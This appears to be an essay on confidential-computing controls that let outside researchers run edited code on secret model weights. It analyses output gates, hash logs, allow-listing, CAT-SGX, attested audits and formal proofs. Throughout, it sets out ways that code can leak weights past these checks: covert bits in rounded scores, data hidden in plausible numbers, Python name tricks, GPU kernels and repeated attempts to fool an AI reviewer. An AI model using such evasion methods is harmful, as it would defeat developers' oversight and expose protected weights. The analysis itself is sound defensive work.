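A thief can use the compressed difference if the secret model is a fine-tuned version of one the thief already has. The change to a 6,000-by-6,000 matrix can sometimes be approximated by multiplying two thin matrices of 6,000 × 16 numbers each, which together take up 384 KB, compared with 72 MB for the full matrix. For a model with 80 layers and four such matrices in each, the total is 123 MB. This wouldn't work for a model trained from scratch, or if fine-tuning changed the weights in a more complicated way.

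No limit on output volume can separate legitimate outputs from valuable secrets, because some legitimate outputs are far larger than some secrets. For example, a 1 KB limit would block the probe but let the architecture through.

### Fixed forms and human review

The gate could instead accept only certain kinds of result, such as one score per run, between 0 and 1 and rounded to three decimal places. Each score has 1,001 possible values, so it can carry at most log₂ 1,001, or about 10 bits. A dishonest script could ignore the probe and use the score to send a small piece of the architecture summary. The one-kilobyte summary is about 8,000 bits, so sending all of it would take about 800 runs, or 40 days at twenty runs a day.

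With an AI agent making 900 runs a day, it would take less than a day. So a gate that limits the form of each result must also limit the number of runs, which reduces one of the main benefits of leaving out approval.

Much of the work also needs more output than one score. The researcher in the example noticed that a high score came from the length of the statements, probably by looking at which statements the probe got right. That requires one bit per statement, or 1,000 bits per run. At twenty runs a day, the gate would let out 2.5 KB a day, enough to hold the architecture summary. Researchers also need error messages to fix crashes, but a script can be written to crash deliberately and put any data in the message. The platform could return only the type of error and a line number, and researchers could do most debugging on a mock model.

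People could review the outputs instead of the code, as they do in secure environments for health records. A reviewer would question a large file of unexplained numbers and approve a graph of accuracy by layer. But a script can hide data in the last digits of plausible results, where no reviewer could reliably spot it. Rounding the results protects against this better than reviewing them does.

Reviewing outputs also brings back the delay. At two minutes each, twenty outputs take 40 minutes of a reviewer's time, the same as twenty small edits. Letting the researcher view results on a screen wouldn't remove the need for review, because a camera can record the screen.

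| Control | Works best against | What can still get out | Cost to the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume limit | Copying all the weights | Architecture details and compressed knowledge | Large files take weeks |
| Fixed form, with a limit on runs | Nearly all fast leaks | A few bits per run | No unexpected kinds of result |
| Human review | Files that look wrong | Data hidden in plausible numbers | A wait for each result |

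The controls probably work best together. The gate could release rounded scores and short lists immediately, which is enough to choose the next layer, and send larger files to a reviewer at the end of the day. A volume limit would apply to everything. The developer would still have to decide how much to worry about revealing the architecture. If the researcher already knows it under a confidentiality agreement, the gate can release much more.

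### A record of code nobody approved

Under this design, attestation no longer shows which script ran. If part of the model leaked, the developer couldn't tell which run was responsible. A researcher who published a probe's score also couldn't prove which version of the script produced it.

The platform can recover most of this if it includes a measured loader, which adds each script's hash to a run-time register and a log. Because the sandbox confines the script, the loader can start it without waiting for anyone's approval. The developer would compare only the launch and boot values with *R*, and use the run-time register to check that the log was complete.

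Such a log is more complete than it could be on an ordinary machine because the sandbox has no network connection. Every library and every line typed into a notebook has to pass through the platform, which can hash it on the way. The platform should also hash the data, since a script could read instructions from the list of statements and execute them.

The monitor should do the hashing instead of IMA, because IMA depends on a trustworthy Linux kernel. Wang and colleagues add that attackers can bypass IMA with a malicious storage device.

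A hash can hide the script from the developer, but a short edit is easy to guess from a plain hash. A developer who had seen the morning's version could hash it with each possible layer number until one matched the logged hash. The researcher can prevent this by choosing a long random number *r* and having the platform log H(*r* || *script*). If a dispute arises, the researcher gives *r* and the script to an auditor, who recalculates the hash.

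Liu and Sharma use hashes in a similar way to let a verifier confirm that a training run followed a declared procedure without seeing the procedure. Each entry in their log contains the hash of the previous one. They sign each entry with a new key that then expires, so someone who steals the current key can't rewrite earlier entries.

An auditor relying on the log alone would find a leak too late, but the output gate limits how much a script can leak before anyone reads the log. Suppose the auditor reads it every Friday. At twenty runs a day and 10 bits per run, a dishonest researcher could extract 125 bytes in the working week, compared with 50 MB under the daily volume limit alone.

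## Can a property of the code be certified instead of its exact contents?

A two-layer platform runs the researcher's script without checking it, so the sandbox and the output gate have to stop anything harmful. The developer could instead have a program check each script for a required property, such as making no network calls. In property-based attestation, the verifier accepts any software that satisfies a stated property, without needing its exact contents. After the change from layer 20 to layer 24, the checker examines the new version, so nobody at the developer has to read it.

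The verifier can accept *m* if a checker it trusts has found that the program with that hash satisfies a property *P*, rather than requiring *m* to be in the list of hashes *R*. People still have to agree on *P* and the checker, but they can do this once, before the day's work begins.

*Attestable Audit* traces the general principle of certifying a property of code, instead of its exact contents, to a 2004 paper by Sadeghi and Stüble, who argued that verifiers care about what software does and not which file does it. In the protocols that followed, somebody inspected each version and certified it or put it on a published list. These protocols could hide from the verifier which approved version was running, but every new version needed a new inspection. If the code is edited twenty times a day, that inspection has to be automatic.

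Rice's theorem shows that no automatic checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. For example, a script might open a network connection only if a very long calculation ends in a 7, and the checker may have to run the whole calculation to find out. A practical checker therefore has to reject some harmless programs, add checks that run alongside the program, or require the author to supply a proof.

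### Hidden code that calls only listed functions

Trask and colleagues' procedure for double-blind evaluations uses a tool called syft-restrict to check the hidden parts of each party's code against an allow-list of functions and reject anything not on the list.

Trask and colleagues reason that any program consists of smaller functions, which consist of still smaller ones, and that the smallest contain no trade secrets. PyTorch's function for adding two arrays is public, so a developer who writes a model entirely in such functions only needs to hide how it combines them. If none of the listed functions can send data out of the enclave, they conclude, the hidden code can't either. The conclusion depends on four premises, two of which they leave unstated:

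1. The hidden code calls only functions on the list.
2. No listed function sends data out, or writes it to a place from which something else will send it.
3. The hidden code has no way to act except through these calls.
4. The result doesn't carry the secret to somebody who shouldn't have it.

Python makes it hard to establish which functions a piece of code calls. The expression `getattr(torch, "sa" + "ve")` fetches PyTorch's function for saving files, although the word "save" appears nowhere in the text. The line `torch.add = torch.save` makes every later call to `torch.add` write a file instead of doing addition. Even `a + b` can run arbitrary code, because a Python object can define what the plus sign does.

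A checker can ban these features, but it has to find them all. RestrictedPython, a tool for running a limited form of Python, has had to add bans over the years. According to its changelog, it now forbids imports of the form `from a import *`, because they could bring in names that replace protected built-in functions. Its developers also warn that it is safe only with CPython, the standard version of the language. Trask and colleagues do not explain how syft-restrict deals with such tricks. The probe needs only arithmetic, loops and a few calls to functions with fixed names, so the checker could allow only these and reject everything else.

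Somebody also has to read the listed functions carefully. For example, PyTorch's `from_file` can tie an array to a file on disk so that every change to the array also changes the file. If `from_file` were on the list, hidden code could use ordinary addition to write secrets to disk. Functions that load saved objects or download models are risky too. The compiled code beneath PyTorch may also contain memory-handling bugs that hidden code could trigger with carefully chosen numbers.

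Custom GPU kernels break the argument more directly. A kernel written in Triton receives the memory addresses of its arrays and can calculate other addresses from them. A kernel that should read only the activations could also read the weights if both belong to the same process. The list can't include a kernel the researcher has just written, and listing the function that launches kernels would allow all of them. Kernels that torch.compile generates from listed functions are less worrying if the developer trusts the compiler. Gemini's code also went beyond open functions, so the tool couldn't check all of it.

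Even with a perfect checker and list, the result could still carry the secret. In the Gemini evaluation, Google's hidden code might have copied the prompts into the model's answers, but those answers went to AVERI, which already had the prompts. In the probe experiment, the results go to the researcher, while the secret belongs to the developer. A script can use `weights[0:1000]` to select a thousand numbers and return them as its result without making a network call.

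Trask and colleagues anticipate part of this problem by requiring the evaluator's hidden code to use functions that are "non-ip-leaking" and cannot reach the network. But whether a script leaks depends on how it combines functions. The probe needs multiplication, for example, and multiplying the weights by 1 returns the weights. Allow-listing therefore protects the researcher's statements from the developer's code quite well, but it protects the weights from the researcher's code only if that code never receives them or if an output gate limits what it can return.

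Under the published procedure, the twenty edits would still need twenty approvals. But the developer could agree in advance to accept any version in which only the hidden part has changed and the check has passed. Changing the layer, reading a different word and adding a control for statement length would then be approved in seconds. The new library would take longer, because somebody would first have to decide which of its functions belong on the list and read everything those functions call. Trask and colleagues hope that the process will eventually require almost no human work, and compare the goal to the padlock icon in a web browser.

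### Checks inside the compiled program

A checker that works on compiled code avoids Python's tricks with names because it examines the instructions the processor will execute. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2020) built such a system for Intel SGX in *Confidential Attestation*. In one intended use, which is close to the probe experiment, a drug company runs a secret program on a hospital's records, and the hospital limits the answer to a single bit or byte.

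Their prototype, CAT-SGX, divides the work between a large tool that nobody has to trust and a small one that everybody can inspect:

1. The program's author compiles it with a modified compiler, which puts a short safety test next to every risky instruction.
2. The compiler also lists every place to which the program may jump when the destination isn't fixed in advance.
3. The author sends the compiled program and the list to the enclave over an encrypted connection.
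4. A verifier in the enclave follows every path through the program and confirms that each test is in place and that no jump can skip one.
5. The loader fills in the real memory limits and starts the program.

Suppose an instruction writes a number to address *a*. The added test checks that *a* lies between the lowest and highest permitted addresses, and ends the program if it doesn't. A dishonest author could use a compiler that leaves out the tests, but the verifier would reject the program. Attestation covers only the verifier and the other software in the enclave at the start, so *m* stays the same whichever program arrives.

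CAT-SGX has seven policies:

| Policy | What it enforces |
|---|---|
| P0 | The program can use only permitted channels, which encrypt its output and can limit the number of bits |
| P1 | The program can't write to memory outside the enclave |
| P2 | It can't do so indirectly by moving its stack, the area for temporary values |
| P3 | It can't alter the enclave's own security data |
| P4 | It can't change its code or load more code while running |
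| P5 | It can't jump past the tests |
| P6 | It stops if interruptions become too frequent, since some attacks read secrets by interrupting an enclave |

The trusted part has fewer than 2,000 lines of new code, plus some existing libraries, and compiles to 1.9 MB. The corresponding core library in the Ryoan sandbox is about 19 MB.

Liu and colleagues measured slowdowns of 0.3% to 25% on ten standard test programs with P1 to P5 in force. Adding P6 raised the maximum to 39.8%. A small neural network, the closest of the ten to the researcher's work, ran 20% slower without P6 and 23% slower with it. A web server took 14% longer to respond on average with all the policies in force. These slowdowns are quite modest for code that nobody has approved.

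If the researcher wrote the probe in C, CAT-SGX could probably handle all the edits. Simple test programs each took from several seconds to tens of seconds to compile. At 30 seconds per compile, twenty edits would take ten minutes, plus the verifier's time. The researcher would need the source code of any new library to compile it with the modified compiler and link it into the program. NVIDIA's closed libraries would fail verification because they lack the checks that compiler adds.

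Because the researcher's script is in Python, the verifier would check the Python interpreter instead of the script. The interpreter is a C program, so in principle the researcher could compile it with the tests and submit the result. Every write by the interpreter would then pass through a test, whatever script it was running, so the researcher could edit the script without another check.

This solution is incomplete because P1 to P5 stop a program from smuggling data out through memory but let it read everything inside the enclave. If the weights are there, the script can copy them into its result, and only the output limit in P0 can prevent this.

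CAT-SGX also falls short of what PyTorch needs. It doesn't cover GPUs, and run-time compilation with Triton or torch.compile would violate P4. It doesn't support multithreaded programs either because, as Liu and colleagues explained, one thread could change a value after another had checked it but before the program used it. They suggested remedies but did not implement them.

### An auditor in an enclave

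Unlike the first two methods, *Attestable Audit* does not fix the check or the rules. An auditor program in a TEE can run any automatic test on private source code. The hardware then signs a certificate containing the verdict, and the verifier never sees the code.

The verdict is useful only if it concerns the program that is actually running. *Attestable Audit* establishes this by combining the audit with an attestable build. In the probe experiment, the process would go like this:

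1. The researcher sends the source and build settings to the attestable builder. Its certificate contains the hash of the source, the hash of the settings and the measurement of the finished program.
2. The researcher sends the same source and settings to the auditor, with any private material that the tests need. The auditor's certificate contains the hashes of all three, the public rules for the audit and the verdict.
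3. The enclave starts the program and attests to its measurement in the usual way.
4. The developer rebuilds the public builder and auditor programs, or inspects their published files, and confirms that their measurements match those in the certificates.
5. The developer checks that the two certificates contain the same source and settings, and that the measurement in the build certificate matches the running program.

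With invented two-digit hashes, a valid set of documents looks like this:

| Document | Source | Settings | Program | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build certificate | 58 | 12 | 71 | |
| Audit certificate | 58 | 12 | | Passed |
| Enclave's report | | | 71 | |

The matching 58s connect the verdict to the build, and the matching 71s connect the build to the running program. If the researcher changes layer 20 to layer 24 and rebuilds, the source hash might become 63. The old audit certificate contains 58, so the researcher can't use it for the new version.

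A Python script doesn't need the build certificate because the machine runs the same file the researcher wrote. *Attestable Audit* compares the script's hash in the audit certificate with the hash Linux's IMA recorded when the script ran. A measured loader could supply the same hash, and would also let the developer block the script from starting without a valid certificate. Each edit would then require one automatic audit.

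*Attestable Audit* gives no timings, so it's unclear how long that audit would take. The prototype ran a syntax check and a Bandit scan in an SGX virtual machine on Microsoft's cloud and produced a valid signed certificate for a Python script, but the paper doesn't report a trial of the complete chain with a builder and a running program. Bandit normally takes seconds on a few hundred lines, so twenty audits should be quick, but the developer would want a much stricter test before releasing the weights.

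The certificates are more promising for libraries. An audit certificate applies to every machine that runs the same code, so an approved-package registry could store one beside each package. If the researcher's new library had already been audited for another project, it would be ready immediately. But an audit of the script alone doesn't cover its libraries, and the library versions in the audit have to match those in the build. If the machine loads a library at run time, the library file can change without affecting either certificate, so the machine has to measure it separately.

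Since the researcher can choose which verdicts to show, *Attestable Audit* advises the verifier to specify the audit it requires. It also recommends that a neutral party host the auditor, because someone with physical access and a reason to cheat could use the TEE.fail attack to forge certificates. A cloud company would often be neutral, but Google wouldn't have been in the Gemini evaluation. If the manufacturer later stops trusting a version of its hardware's firmware, somebody has to repeat every audit that ran on that version.

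### Which properties can a machine check?

A verdict from an attested auditor is only as good as the test behind it, and some properties are much easier to test than others:

| Property | Can a program check it today? |
|---|---|
| Every library matches the lock file | Yes, by comparing hashes |
| The script can't reach the network | Yes, if a sandbox blocks all connections |
| The result is one score with three decimal places | Yes, at the output gate |
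| A compiled program writes only to its own memory | Yes, for simple programs, with added tests |
| A library never crashes on inputs up to a certain size | Yes, for a growing number of libraries, with a proof |
| The result depends on the weights only through one layer's activations | Sometimes, for small programs in a restricted language |
| The probe detects falsehood and not statement length | No, only experiments can give evidence for this |
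| The results reveal nothing about the training data | No |

The last property is hard even to define. The probe's score depends on the activations, which depend on the weights, which depend on the training data, so the rule, if taken literally, would forbid nearly every informative result about the model.

Differential privacy offers a weaker, precise definition. A procedure *M* satisfies it if, for any two sets of training data *D* and *D*′ that differ in one document, and any set of results *O*,

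Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *O*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *O*].

With a small ε, nobody can learn much from the result about whether a particular document was in the training data. The usual method is to add random noise in proportion to how much one document could change the result. For the probe, measuring that exactly would require retraining the model without each document in turn. Without better information, the checker has to assume that a single document could move the score from 0 to 1. At ε = 1, the standard noise would then have a standard deviation of about 1.4, which is larger than the score's range.

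The developer could train the model with differential privacy, although this usually makes the model worse. Every script that used only the finished model would then have the property, so there would be nothing to check in the script.

### Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries

A mathematical proof can establish much more about a program than a scan like Bandit's. Liu and colleagues rejected proofs as impractical in 2020. They wrote that a proof could be a thousand times larger than the program, and that the tools couldn't handle large blocks of code, such as those with over 10,000 instructions.

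AI has made formal verification more practical. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), written with the company Theorem, reports that the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic notes that such work used to take years of expert effort.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for testing open-source software, which feeds programs huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make them crash. Anthropic's system turned these tests into precise statements, which Claude then proved. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test calls a library. The proofs show that for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety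 error or a failed assertion (a condition the programmer expected to hold).

*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET, reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines for the proof checker Rocq, with roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. During this work, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

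Nobody has to read the 180 million lines. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI model writes nonsense, because a small proof checker rejects any invalid proof. The researcher's own AI agent could therefore write the proof for each edit, even if the developer had no reason to trust the agent. Repeated attempts might get a malicious script past an AI reviewer, but a sound proof checker would reject an invalid proof every time.

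### How far is this from proving that research code can't leak?

A script that copies the weights into its results file can run without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The 123 libraries' proofs therefore leave out the property that matters most to the developer, and they also concern a different kind of program:

| | Proofs for 123 libraries | Probe experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Property | No crash, memory error or failed assertion | No leak of the weights |
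| Code | Compiled test programs | Python that changes twenty times a day |
| Hardware | A model of a RISC-V processor | An x86 processor and a GPU |
| Threads | Not covered if there are several | Usually several |
| Libraries loaded at run time | Not covered | Many |
| Input | Under 64 MB | Hundreds of gigabytes of weights |

The difference in processors may soon matter less. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, October 2026) presents what the security company Zellic believes is the first published proof of its kind for x86, the processor type that Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP use. The proof covers the complete behaviour of a Linux process running one program, with the standard C library built in. Leip describes the x86 instruction set as notably harder to model than RISC-V. GPUs would need their own models.

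The developer would also have to state precisely what "no leak" means. Let *A*(*W*) be the activations that a model with weights *W* produces at the permitted layers for the researcher's statements. A reasonable rule is that for any two sets of weights *W* and *W*′,

if *A*(*W*) = *A*(*W*′), then *result*(*W*) = *result*(*W*′).

The result can then depend on the weights only through the permitted activations. If the developer permits every layer, changing from layer 20 to layer 24 still satisfies the rule, and only the proof has to be redone. A script that returns `weights[0:1000]` breaks the rule, because two models could produce the same activations for these statements and still differ in those thousand numbers.

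Such a rule would be easy to get wrong. The one above permits a script to return all the activations, and it ignores how long the script takes to run, so it would allow a timing signal. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), two specialists at a verification company, warn in *The proof is in the spec* that a proof establishes only what its specification and model of the program cover. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, writing the specification becomes the bottleneck. That could be worthwhile for the probe experiment, because people would have to agree on the specification once instead of reading twenty edits.

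Proving a property of each edit to ordinary PyTorch code still seems a long way off, because the proof would have to cover PyTorch, the GPU libraries and Python as well as the changed line. Part of Anthropic's work suggests an easier route. OpenNET reports that Claude also wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of how CPython behaves. The interpreter and CPython gave the same result on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs, and the differences were known edge cases.

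A developer could extend such an interpreter so that scripts can obtain activations but never weights, and prove this for every script that the interpreter accepts. Each release of the interpreter would then need a proof, but the researcher's edits would not, which seems far more realistic than one proof per edit. PyTorch wouldn't run in the interpreter, but the probe's arithmetic could, with a reviewed model server doing the GPU work. The same approach could strengthen other parts that rarely change, such as CAT-SGX's verifier or Erebor's monitor.

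A program that has been proved correct can still fail if the software it runs on has a bug. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post by kirancodes, describes testing a version of the compression library zlib that had been proved correct in the language Lean. The tests found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that the program ran on. A proved interpreter on a confidential GPU would likewise depend on the Linux kernel, the GPU driver and the model server running beside it, and a similar bug in any of them could expose the weights.
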